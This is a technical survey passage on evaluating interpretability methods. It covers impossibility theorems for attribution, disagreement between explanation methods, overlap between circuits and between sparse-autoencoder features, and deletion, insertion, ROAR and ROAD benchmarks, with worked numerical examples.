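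So axioms mostly make a preference explicit, though they can still rule out methods that serve no reasonable purpose. One test, which Sarpong and Commey credit to Adebayo and colleagues, can show that a method is wrong without comparing it to another. It replaces a network's trained weights with random ones and checks whether the explanation changes. A heatmap that stays much the same whatever the weights are can't explain what the network learned. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, failed this test.

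### What the impossibility theorem says

Some appealing axioms limit what a method can tell us about a model. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove that any complete and linear method, such as IG or SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves near an input. Linearity here means that when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone.

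The theorem assumes a moderately rich class of models, which roughly means that a model can be changed away from the input without changing it nearby. Neural networks easily meet this condition. The theorem also assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the region where we want to know the model's behaviour.

One feature is enough to see why the theorem holds. Take the input x = 1, the baseline 0 and two models:

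| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Slope at 1 | Any complete score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3x up to x = 0.5, then 2 − x | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Completeness requires the score to equal the change in output, so any complete method gives both models a score of 1. But a small increase in the feature raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. Suppose an analyst who sees a score of 1 answers "rising" with probability p. The analyst is then right about the first model with probability p and about the second with probability 1 − p. The average is one half, no better than a coin toss. The theorem extends this bound to many features and to other questions about local behaviour, such as whether small changes in a feature affect the output.

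The result rules out only a worst-case guarantee, so IG might still do well on the networks people train. It also doesn't cover methods that are not complete, such as the gradient, which distinguishes the two models in the table.

Knowing more about the model can also make a complete score informative. Bilodeau and colleagues consider models of the form axⁿ − x. With a baseline of 0, the score at x = 1 is a − 1, so anyone who knows n can work out a and therefore the whole model. If n = 2 and a = 0.8, the score is −0.2 and the slope at x = 1 is +0.6. Someone who read the minus sign as "raising this feature lowers the output" would be wrong, even though the score and n are enough to work out the correct slope.

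Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it narrows down the model's possible predictions on other inputs more than the prediction being explained does alone. Even the gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because the slope at one point puts no limit on outputs elsewhere. It becomes informative if we know that the model's slopes and curvature are small. Similarly, SHAP values are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any size, but informative if we know that the tree is sufficiently shallow.

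The 2024 theorem is about what can be inferred from one method's scores, so it gives no reason to expect different methods to disagree. It does give a good reason not to be reassured when they agree. In the table above, IG, Shapley values and occlusion agree perfectly on both models, yet the slope cannot be inferred from any of their scores. Later accounts of the theorem can mislead on this point. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as showing that no method can satisfy linearity, completeness and a criterion of faithfulness together, so that disagreement between methods is not accidental.

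A separate result, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), comes closer to that summary. It proves that when features are collinear (nearly interchangeable in the data), no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. "Complete" here refers to ordering the features, not to attributions adding up to the output. Equally good models may rely on different members of an interchangeable pair, so a ranking that is faithful to each model must change between them. This conflict is between explanations of different models and would arise even if everybody used the same attribution method.

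### Complementary explanations and the need to act

If two methods answer different questions, one response is to keep both answers. Fleisher (2023) argues that explanation methods produce idealised models of a system, like those used in science, and that this partly eases the disagreement problem. An engineer may treat water as a continuous fluid when designing a pipe and as separate molecules when studying evaporation, without deciding which model is correct. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) recommends a collection of explanations because a modest shift in the data can expose errors in any single simplified explanation.

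This defence works when each method has a stated target quantity and estimates it well. It does not apply to the error in analyst A's five-step integral, or to a heatmap that does not depend on the weights.

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, accept that methods measure different things, but object that in a hospital "complementary views must yield actionable guidance". They trained three image networks to classify chest X-rays and compared each network's heatmaps before and after fine-tuning. For 2,430 images that all three classified correctly at both stages, they measured the overlap between the highlighted regions with the Jaccard index:

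| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ are both variants of Grad-CAM. The network with the most stable explanations is InceptionV3 under one method and DenseNet201 under the other, while ResNet50V2 is last under both. Only the top two change places, though Elangovan and Ting call this a complete reversal. The swap still supports their main claim, that the statement "this network has stable explanations" is incomplete unless it names the method.

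Their practical advice is to prefer networks whose stability varies little between methods, which favours DenseNet201. DenseNet201 also has the higher worst result, 0.690 against InceptionV3's 0.643. But low variation is a poor goal by itself, because a network that scored 0.1 under both methods would show no variation. Measuring variation also requires comparing overlaps across methods, and a method that highlights larger regions gets more overlap by chance. If two unrelated heatmaps each cover 80% of an image at random, their expected overlap is about 0.67. Without a random control for each method, we can't tell how much of InceptionV3's fall from 0.777 to 0.643 is due to less stable explanations.

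A person who must make a decision needs a precise question, but doesn't need one method to be right in general. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task and then, where possible, running the model on the inputs that matter. If our loan applicant wants to know what an extra €500 a month would do, we can enter a salary of 2.5 into the original loan model and see the logit rise from 6 to 8. The conflict between IG and KernelSHAP is irrelevant to that question. It matters for questions about dividing credit among the inputs, such as which reason for a refusal was the main one. To answer those, the lender has to choose a rule and defend it.

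### Training a model until its explanations agree

Another proposal changes the model instead of the method. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, add a penalty for disagreement to the quantity that training minimises:

training loss = (1 − λ) · prediction error + λ · disagreement

The disagreement term falls as the scores and rankings from the gradient and IG become more correlated, and λ sets its weight. The researchers trained small networks on three tabular datasets, covering bank marketing, house prices and electricity. On the housing data, the share of feature pairs that the gradient and IG ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96% on unseen cases. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which the penalty did not include, rose from 56% to 79%. On the electricity data, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

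Training could have increased agreement between the methods by making their explanations meaningless, so Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features to the data and checked how often these appeared among the top five. For LIME on the electricity data, the rate fell from 11.8% to 9.1% of cases, whereas random rankings would give a rate above 98%. The explanations had clearly not become noise. But useless features are easy to recognise, and the test doesn't show whether the methods ranked the useful ones correctly. The researchers acknowledge that they have no true scores to compare the explanations with, and that consensus alone doesn't make a model more interpretable.

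The training's effect on the networks is only partly clear. Their outputs became closer to linear, which would make many methods agree more. But making networks more linear by penalising large weights instead hardly improved agreement. One possible reason is that the gradient and IG can rank features differently even in a linear model, if IG includes its usual multiplication by the input. For 3x1 + 2x2 at (1, 2), the gradient is (3, 2) and IG from zero gives (3, 4), so the rankings differ. For 10x1 + 0.1x2 at the same point, they are (10, 0.1) and (10, 0.2), so the rankings match. Training for consensus may therefore favour models in which a few features dominate. Both methods are exactly right about both linear models, so the better agreement in the second case comes from the change of model rather than an improvement in either method.

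Explaining the retrained network also doesn't explain the old one. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that models with the same predictions can still get different attributions, so a retrained network might reach its decisions differently even if the decisions were all the same. A bank that has to explain last year's refusals can't do it by explaining a replacement model.

Agreement between explanations can be some evidence that they are correct, if nobody trained for it. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compared equally accurate models and found that those whose explanations agreed more also had explanations closer to the process that generated the data. This finding is about different models and about the data, but it suggests that agreement can be a useful signal when it could easily have failed to appear. Agreement produced by training for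 consensus adds almost no evidence, because it would occur whether or not the explanations were correct. Such training may still be worthwhile for a company that wants its choice of method to matter less, provided that it checks the explanations in some other way.

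## Comparing circuits and learned features

Two attribution methods can score the same words, but the parts that circuit methods and SAEs identify depend on the method. One might return ten attention heads, another 1,000 connections between components, and a third 50 features from a separately trained dictionary. We have to decide what counts as one part before we can ask whether such results agree.

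### Heads, connections and features as units

GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that circuit researchers often study, has 144 attention heads and, in the usual way of drawing its graph, about 32,500 connections. An SAE trained on one of its layers may have 16,384 features. Ten heads are 7% of the model's heads, but ten connections are only 0.03% of its connections, and ten features are 0.06% of the SAE's features. These counts can't be converted into one another at a fixed rate, because a head can have hundreds of connections and a feature can combine the output of many heads. Measuring overlap doesn't help either, because a set of heads and a set of SAE features have no members in common by definition, so their Jaccard index is zero whatever the model does.

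Even two circuits built from the same parts can overlap completely or not at all. For example, two circuits might both use heads A and B in an early layer and heads C and D in a later layer. On some input, A outputs 3 and B outputs 1. C doubles its input, D reverses the sign of its input, and each circuit's output is the sum of C's and D's outputs.

| | Circuit 1 | Circuit 2 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
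| Heads | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D | 1 |
| Connections between heads | A→C, B→D | A→D, B→C | 0 |
| Output | 2 × 3 − 1 = 5 | 2 × 1 − 3 = −1 | |

The two circuits use the same heads but share no connections between heads, and their outputs have opposite signs. Both circuits also need the links from the input to A and B and from C and D to the output. Counting these links raises the overlap of connections from 0 to 4/8, or 0.5.

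The same choice affects how researchers test a circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the selected connections, from source-level evaluation, which keeps every outgoing connection of any component that a selected connection starts from. In the example, source-level evaluation restores the missing connections to both circuits, so they become the same network, with an output of 2 × 4 − 4 = 4. In the language models studied, source-level evaluation raised the measured accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points, so a circuit may score well on this test because of connections that nobody selected.

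### One pair of models, several overlaps

In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) measured how much such choices matter on a task whose structure they knew. They trained transformers with eight layers and 1,024 heads to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. For example, given proofs of p and q, the model should prove "p and q" with the command that joins two statements. Four atomic tasks each need a single rule, and five compositional tasks combine rules, as in proving "(p and q) or r" without a proof of r. The names and irrelevant premises vary at random while the rules stay fixed.

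From each model they extracted three objects:

- The core circuit is a compact set of attention-output channels and MLP neurons that still produces the right step after ablation of the other candidates, which here means replacing their activations with averages.
- The extended support graph comes from a similar search over more types of parts, including those that read from the residual stream, write to it, or set the attention weights.
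- The fixed-loss pruning graph ranks the parts by a learned score and keeps the smallest tested number that holds the model's loss under a chosen limit.

Their main comparison is between two models, so it doesn't show how far two methods agree about one model. One model is dense, while the other has 75% of its weights fixed at zero. Both had a final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Sheng and Fu took the top ten heads, or the top ten groups of connections, from each model's circuits and calculated the Jaccard index. They did this separately for inputs that both models solved and for near misses:

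| What they compared | Solved | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, ties broken by list order | 0.666 | 0.554 |
| Heads, ties broken at random | 0.028 | 0.027 |
| Groups of connections | 0.163 | 0.142 |
| Random control for the groups | 0.155 | 0.137 |

The first two rows use the same extracted graphs and the same scores. Sheng and Fu ranked heads by how many selected connections pass through them, and many heads tied. The deterministic rule took tied heads in list order, which inflates overlap just as breaking ties by column order does for attribution scores. On another pair of models, a different score that left no ties at the cutoff gave an overlap of 0.006, about the same as choosing heads at random.

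The groups in the last two rows pool connections by layer, by the type of part at each end, and by whether those parts belong to the atomic or the compositional circuits. Their overlap is barely above that of the random control (p = 0.32 and 0.39), which draws groups in proportion to their scores in each model. For the solved inputs, the observed overlap of 0.163 looks slightly better than chance (p = 0.04) when compared with a control that draws all groups with equal probability, which averages 0.126. The weighted control may be too strict, because if the same groups score highly in both models, it will draw those groups from both and make real similarity look like chance.

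Extracting circuits twice from the same model gave connection groups that overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80. In the dense model this was well above the random control of about 0.6, but in the sparse model the control was already 0.75 to 0.77. The overlap is therefore good evidence of repeatability in the dense model but almost none in the sparse model. The order of the groups was more informative, since rank-biased overlap was 0.86 to 0.88 in both models, compared with about 0.4 for random orders.

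Some orderings of circuit size did stay stable. Sheng and Fu compared three groups of models that, before reinforcement learning, had trained on a curriculum covering all the tasks, on the atomic tasks only, or on the compositional tasks only. They measured the share of available parts that each circuit used. Then they extracted the core circuit again and redid the other two graphs with each head's query and key parts (which together set its attention weights) separated instead of merged. The shares moved by at most 0.024 on average, and all three pairwise orderings held for the core circuit and the other two graphs in both training distributions they tried.

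But this stability is within each object. Their tables give different orders for different objects:

| Object | Largest | Middle | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core circuit | atomic only | compositional only | curriculum |
| Pruning graph, loss limit 0.12 | atomic only | curriculum | compositional only |
| Pruning graph, loss limit 0.04 | curriculum | atomic only | compositional only |

The training that produces the smallest circuits therefore depends on the object, and the training that produces the largest depends on both the object and the loss limit. Two extractions of the same size may contain different parts.

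Sheng and Fu ran an intervention whose result doesn't depend on overlap between models. In the sparse model, they ablated the parts of each compositional circuit that lay outside the matching atomic circuits. Accuracy on the compositional tasks fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on the matching atomic tasks stayed at 99.5% or higher. These parts evidently matter for combining rules in that model, although the same intervention in the dense model had no effect on two of the five tasks. Sheng and Fu ask researchers to report which graph they extracted, the threshold, the rule for ties, the random control and the level at which they compare circuits.

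### Many circuits for one behaviour

Two researchers who agree on all these choices can still find different circuits that both pass every test. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data determine its value under stated assumptions. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the tests used in mechanistic interpretability identify a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

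Their first search started with circuits and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. It then looked for logic gates that each circuit's neurons could be computing. On average, a circuit's activations were consistent with about 536 different assignments of gates to neurons.

XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a", among other ways. In the second search, Méloux and colleagues started with two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could hold their intermediate values. They tested each group by swapping in activations from another input, as in distributed alignment search. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and the search found a total of 159 successful ways to match their intermediate values to groups of neurons.

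The counts grew quickly with network size. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of interpreted circuits from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the counts, up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, a small section at the end had 3,209 valid circuits.

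These counts may exaggerate the problem. A perfect circuit can stay perfect after gaining a connection that does nothing, so some of the 85 could be padded versions of others. A circuit for XOR also has to get only four combinations of inputs right, and a more complex behaviour would rule out more candidates. But padding can't explain why two different algorithms both passed the intervention test.

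Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found something similar in GPT-2 when it completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. They searched for a set of connections that could do the task with all other connections set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each always gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name. They shared 96 of the 2,351 connections that appeared in either, or 4.1%. Random sets of the same sizes would share about 46, so the overlap was small but roughly twice what chance would give. Removing either set from the full model reduced accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing, so each set looked necessary as well as sufficient.

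Chen and colleagues found 20 such sets to test whether the sets shared a small essential core, but the part common to all of them kept shrinking as more were found. They also found a solution with just three connections, and could still find good alternatives after ruling out any one of the three.

They conclude that GPT-2 has many mechanisms for this task at once. Their evidence better supports the weaker claim that many sets of connections *can* do the task in isolation. A search over 32,500 connections may assemble a route that the intact model hardly uses, and choosing between two names is a fairly easy test.

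Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly studied circuits for copying, where the model should produce D after "A B C D … A B C". They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed sample. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with ACDC, an algorithm that removes connections that barely affect the output. Circuits for different bands contained different connections, and circuits for rare tokens were larger.

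Bayat Makou and colleagues found no reliable sign that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms, although the diagrams might suggest that they do. They tested this by running each band's circuit on tokens from the other bands. The connections that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components, and the tests detected that difference.

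The two studies are compatible. Chen and colleagues penalised shared connections, so their result shows how different two successful circuits can be. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran a standard algorithm without this penalty, and it repeatedly returned much of the same core. In both studies, low overlap between two circuits was poor evidence that they did different things. So two circuit methods can return very different diagrams without either being wrong.

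### Dictionaries from different seeds and sizes

Comparing SAEs takes the extra step of matching their features, because feature 12 in one dictionary is unrelated to feature 12 in another. Researchers match features by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. An SAE has one direction for detecting each feature and another for writing it back. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two SAEs one to one, maximising the average similarity, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner under both kinds of direction, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of features were shared between SAEs with 131,000 features trained on the language model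 Llama 3 8B, and 42% between SAEs with about 33,000 features trained on a small Pythia model. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Some of these features had clear meanings, so any single SAE probably misses features that a person would find useful.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that researchers can achieve much better consistency. They measure it as

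consistency = (1/n) · Σ over matched pairs of |cosine similarity|

where n is the number of features and the pairs come from the one-to-one matching that gives the highest total. On the same small Pythia model, TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active at a time, scored 0.80.

The figures of 42% and 0.80 can both be true. If 60% of pairs had a similarity of 1 and the rest had 0.5, the average would be 0.80, but only 60% would pass a threshold of 0.7. Song and colleagues also used dictionaries half as large, trained them on a different part of the model, and chose the settings that gave the highest consistency. So an average of 0.80 is possible, but a typical SAE may do worse. Similarity also varied with how common the features were, from 0.51 for the rarest to 0.96 for the most common. An auditor looking for signs of rare behaviour would therefore depend on the least consistent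 part of the dictionary.

Studies have produced conflicting results on which type of SAE is most consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than the older type, which uses a penalty to limit activity, while Paulo and Belrose found the opposite. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues' *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) supports Paulo and Belrose's finding. On GPT-2, 0.3% of the older type's features almost never reappeared in other runs, compared with 9.8% for TopK at similar sparsity, although the older type reconstructed the activations less accurately. Part of the conflict may come from rarely active features, which made up more of the older type's dictionary in Song and colleagues' experiment and lowered its average consistency.

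The features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns also depend on the size of its dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) inserted features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been missing that information. Others made it worse because the smaller SAE already held the same information in another form.

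They illustrate the second case with coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each of three colours and three shapes, while a large one has nine, one for each combination. A blue square activates two features in the small dictionary but only one in the large one, so training for sparsity favours combinations. Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions and "blue square" is an equal mix of them. Its similarity to each is then 0.71, so it matches both at a threshold of 0.7 but neither at 0.75.

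Leask and colleagues could also split features into simpler ones. "Einstein", for example, split into features including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They doubt that SAEs find a unique and complete list of indivisible features, and suggest choosing the dictionary size to suit the task. A count such as "this model has 40 features about chemistry" then depends partly on the dictionary.

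Gerasimov and colleagues studied the features that fail to reappear. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About half the features reappeared almost every time and a tenth almost never. Removing the unstable features did little harm to the reconstruction, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones. As a group, the unstable features occupied a similar region of activation space in every run.

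A small example shows how a region can be reproducible when its features are not. Suppose one run finds the first three directions below and another run finds the other three:

run 1: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

run 2: (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3)

The highest similarity between a feature in one run and a feature in the other is 0.67, so with a threshold of 0.7, no feature counts as reappearing. But both sets of features span the same three-dimensional space.

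Features that reappear across runs are not necessarily the ones the model uses. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, that recurrence alone doesn't validate a feature's meaning. If SAE training favours "blue square" over "blue", it may do so in every run, whichever one the model uses.

### Whether a coarser description helps

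One response to this instability is to compare at a coarser level, such as subspaces instead of features, or circuits' functions instead of their connections. Similarly, two samples of gas can be compared by temperature and pressure even though their molecules are in different places. Several results above support this approach. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise unstable features in one run, and it worked almost as well on another. Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits differed in their connections but could perform each other's functions. In one of Sheng and Fu's examples, the dense and sparse models used different components but followed the same broad path from reading the premises to writing the answer.

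But coarser categories also overlap more by chance. Sheng and Fu drew connections at random for each model, according to how many each head had, and grouped them by head. These random groups overlapped by 0.25 on the solved inputs, more than the 0.163 they observed for real groups of connections.

Comparing subspaces has the same problem. By one measure of dimension, the unstable features in GPT-2 spread over about 60% of the activation space. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the squared length of a typical direction, so two unrelated runs would appear to have a lot in common. The classifier's transfer between runs is better evidence of shared structure, since a large subspace alone would not produce it.

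A coarser description can also leave out what someone wants to know. In the four-head example, the circuits were identical at the level of heads but gave outputs of opposite signs. The six-feature and nine-feature dictionaries might span the same space of colours and shapes, which is enough to find out whether the model represents colour at all, but an engineer who wants to suppress "blue" also needs to know which direction to edit.

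Coarser comparison seems most useful when it leads to a prediction that could turn out false. The claim that two models follow the same broad path is weak if someone decides which differences to ignore after seeing both diagrams. It is much better to predict that one circuit will work on the other circuit's inputs, because anyone can check this by running the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues' version of this test could have missed advantages smaller than one to three percentage points, depending on the model, and it did not cover specialisation within individual components. Such a test can also compare a set of heads with a set of connections, although the result still depends on what replaces the parts left out.

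## Removing features and retraining the model

Researchers can compare attribution methods by removing each one's top-ranked features and running the model again. This comparison uses only the rankings, so it works even for methods whose scores measure different quantities. But researchers have to replace the removed features with something, and the model may respond to the replacement as well as to the removal.

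### Deletion and insertion tests

In a deletion test, the researcher replaces an input's features with an uninformative value, such as black for pixels, one at a time from the highest-ranked to the lowest, and records the model's output after each step. The deletion score is the area under the curve of these outputs, or roughly their average. A low score is good because it means the output fell early. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred input and restores the features in the same order, so a high score is good. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) gives the example of a photograph that a network confidently classifies as an albatross. Deleting pixels in the order of their IG scores gives a deletion score of 0.27, about what we would see if the network stayed certain until 27% of the pixels were gone and its output then dropped to zero.

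Like sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the two tests can prefer different rankings. Take a model with three features that are each on (1) or off (0):

f = 4x1x2 + x3

With everything on, f is 5. The Shapley values and IG scores are both (2, 2, 1) with a baseline of zero, so both methods rank x3 last. Here is how that ranking compares with one that puts x3 second:

| Order | Outputs during deletion | Average (lower is better) | Outputs during insertion | Average (higher is better) |
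|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 5, 1, 1, 0 | 1.75 | 0, 0, 4, 5 | 2.25 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 5, 1, 0, 0 | 1.5 | 0, 0, 1, 5 | 1.5 |

The Shapley ranking does better than the alternative on the insertion test but worse on the deletion test. Once x1 is gone, x2 contributes nothing, so deleting x3 next lowers the output sooner than deleting x2. Hama and colleagues show that the Shapley order is optimal when the model is an increasing function of a sum of one-feature effects, as in logistic regression, but not in general. Even exact Shapley values can therefore score worse on the deletion test than a ranking chosen only to make the output fall quickly.

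The results also depend on the replacement value. When *Back to the Baseline* compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, the deletion ranking changed considerably with the value that replaced the pixels. The paper also proves for linear models what Han and colleagues found in their experiment, that zeros favour IG and related methods while random noise favours the gradient and SmoothGrad. Ancona and colleagues' example of two investments illustrates the reason. Setting the $100,000 investment to zero lowers the predicted capital by $105,000, compared with $10,000 for the smaller one. Adding a random amount of up to a dollar instead has a larger effect for the smaller investment, changing the prediction by an average of about $5, compared with about $0.53 for the large one.

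Insertion rankings were more stable, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike the training data. *Back to the Baseline* also found that replacements that removed more information made the images less realistic. Most of the replacements weren't neutral, since the networks confidently predicted a class for images that contained only the replacement.

*The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* finds that faithfulness scores also disagree on tabular data, where there are no pixels to blur or black out, leaving users unsure which explanation to trust. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains an attribution method directly on deletion and insertion scores. Good scores, like agreement between explanations, are weaker evidence when researchers train for them.

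### The ROAR procedure

The main objection to these tests is that the model has never seen inputs with pieces missing. Its output may fall because the input is unfamiliar, even if the missing pieces were unimportant. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect on ImageNet. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% on normal photographs to 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph were replaced. A new network trained on photographs with the same share of pixels replaced reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

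They therefore proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a model and calculate attribution scores for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour. Make separate versions of the dataset with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels replaced.
3. Train new models from scratch on each version, five times to average out chance.
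4. Measure their accuracy on test images with the same kind of replacement. Lower accuracy counts as better, because it means that the method found the pixels that carried the information.
5. Compare the result with a random control, which removes random pixels, and with a simple edge detector that ignores the model.

Hooker and colleagues used a small artificial dataset to show the advantage of retraining. Four of its 16 features carry information about the label. The researchers tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features first. When they removed features in that order without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which would wrongly suggest that the ranking was good. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until all 12 useless features had been removed.

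On photographs, the gradient, IG and guided backpropagation did no better than choosing pixels at random, except that guided backpropagation did slightly better when only 10% of the pixels were removed. Squaring each method's scores made it slightly better than random. Two other variants did far better: SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squared scores from several noisy copies of an image, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the scores across those copies.

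The supplementary results also include the reverse test, keep-and-retrain, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and replaces the others. These are the ImageNet accuracies when 10% of the pixels remain:

| Ranking | Top 90% removed (lower is better) | Top 10% kept (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random control | 63.5% | 63.6% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% | 70.4% |
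| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradient) | 11.1% | 63.3% |
| VarGrad (gradient) | 10.4% | 53.4% |

The three basic methods do worse than the random control in the first column but better in the second, and their ranking is reversed. The two best methods in the first column do no better than random in the second. Hooker and colleagues considered keep-and-retrain a poor way to tell methods apart because its results fall in a narrow range. But a method that separated important pixels from unimportant ones should do well on both tests, so the pattern still needs an explanation.

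### How removal can reveal the label

Part of the explanation is that removing a feature can add information about the label. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, illustrate this with the word "and" in film reviews. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it appears in 60 of 100 positive reviews and 50 of 100 negative ones. Guessing "positive" when the word appears and "negative" otherwise gives 55% accuracy. Researchers usually calculate the scores for the correct label, so "and" may get a positive score in positive reviews and a negative score in negative ones. Removing the highest-scoring words first then deletes "and" only from positive reviews. Any review that still contains "and" must be negative, and a retrained model that learns this pattern reaches 75% accuracy. Accuracy rises by 20 points even though the interpretability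 method correctly identified the word's effect.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, prove a more general version of this, which they call the Sign issue. It explains why squaring helps: squared scores put strong evidence of either sign near the top, so "and" would disappear from both kinds of review. On MNIST's handwritten digits, with 90% of the pixels removed, IG came last in ROAR, with a retrained accuracy of 97.0% against 78.6% for random removal. In keep-and-retrain, IG came first, with 99.0%. This is probably because IG with a black baseline gives black background pixels a score of zero, so its most positive and most negative pixels both lie on the digit, and either group is enough to recognise it.

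Cai and colleagues prefer keep-and-retrain, partly because it ranks IG above SmoothGrad and the gradient, as they expect from theory. This is a weak reason, because researchers run such tests to find out whether methods with attractive theory work in practice. Their comparison of signed scores with other signed scores is more useful. They point out that the 2018 ROAR results compared signed methods with squared ones, which made the differences between methods look larger. Signs can't fully explain those differences, though, because squaring the scores improved the basic methods only slightly, while SmoothGrad-Squared brought accuracy down to 11%.

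The shape of the removed region can also leak information about the label. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022) describes a hypothetical task in which the label is whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution method marks the object, and ROAR paints over it in grey. The retrained model can then predict the label from the position of the grey patch, so its accuracy doesn't fall and the good method gets a bad score.

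They describe the problem with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. Let C be the class, M the mask that records which pixels the researcher removed, and x′ the altered image. Then

I(C; x′) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is the information that the retrained model can use. The first term on the right comes from the values of the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second term comes from the mask alone. The third term subtracts the information that the mask would add to the altered image. If the removed pixels are all the same grey, the altered image already reveals the mask, so the third term is zero and the retrained model can use all the mask's information.

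The leak was large. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network given only the masks of one IG variant reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

### ROAD fills the gaps less visibly

Rong and colleagues propose a variant called ROAD ("remove and debias"), which makes removed pixels harder to see. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four neighbours that share a side each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones each have a weight of 1/12. If some neighbours are also missing, ROAD solves for all the missing pixels together.

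ROAD's way of filling in removed pixels made the rankings much more consistent. Eight methods were ranked twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 when a fixed colour replaced the removed pixels and 0.61 with ROAD's filling. ROAD's filling also made rankings with and without retraining similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders, so ROAD skips the retraining. Evaluating one method then took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes.

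Skipping retraining also lets ROAD test the model the researcher wanted to explain. But consistency between the two removal orders doesn't guarantee that the rankings are right, because both could share a bias.

### Redundant features and Recursive ROAR

A retrained model may use different features from the original. Suppose x1 and x2 both always equal the label, x3 and x4 are noise, and the original model simply returns x1. As in Janzing and colleagues' example, interventional Shapley values give all the credit to x1, and conditional ones split it equally between x1 and x2. Now remove the top two of the four features and retrain:

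| Ranking | What it removes | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | x1 and x2 | 50% |
| Interventional | x1 and one of the other three at random | 83% |
| Random control | any two features | 92% |
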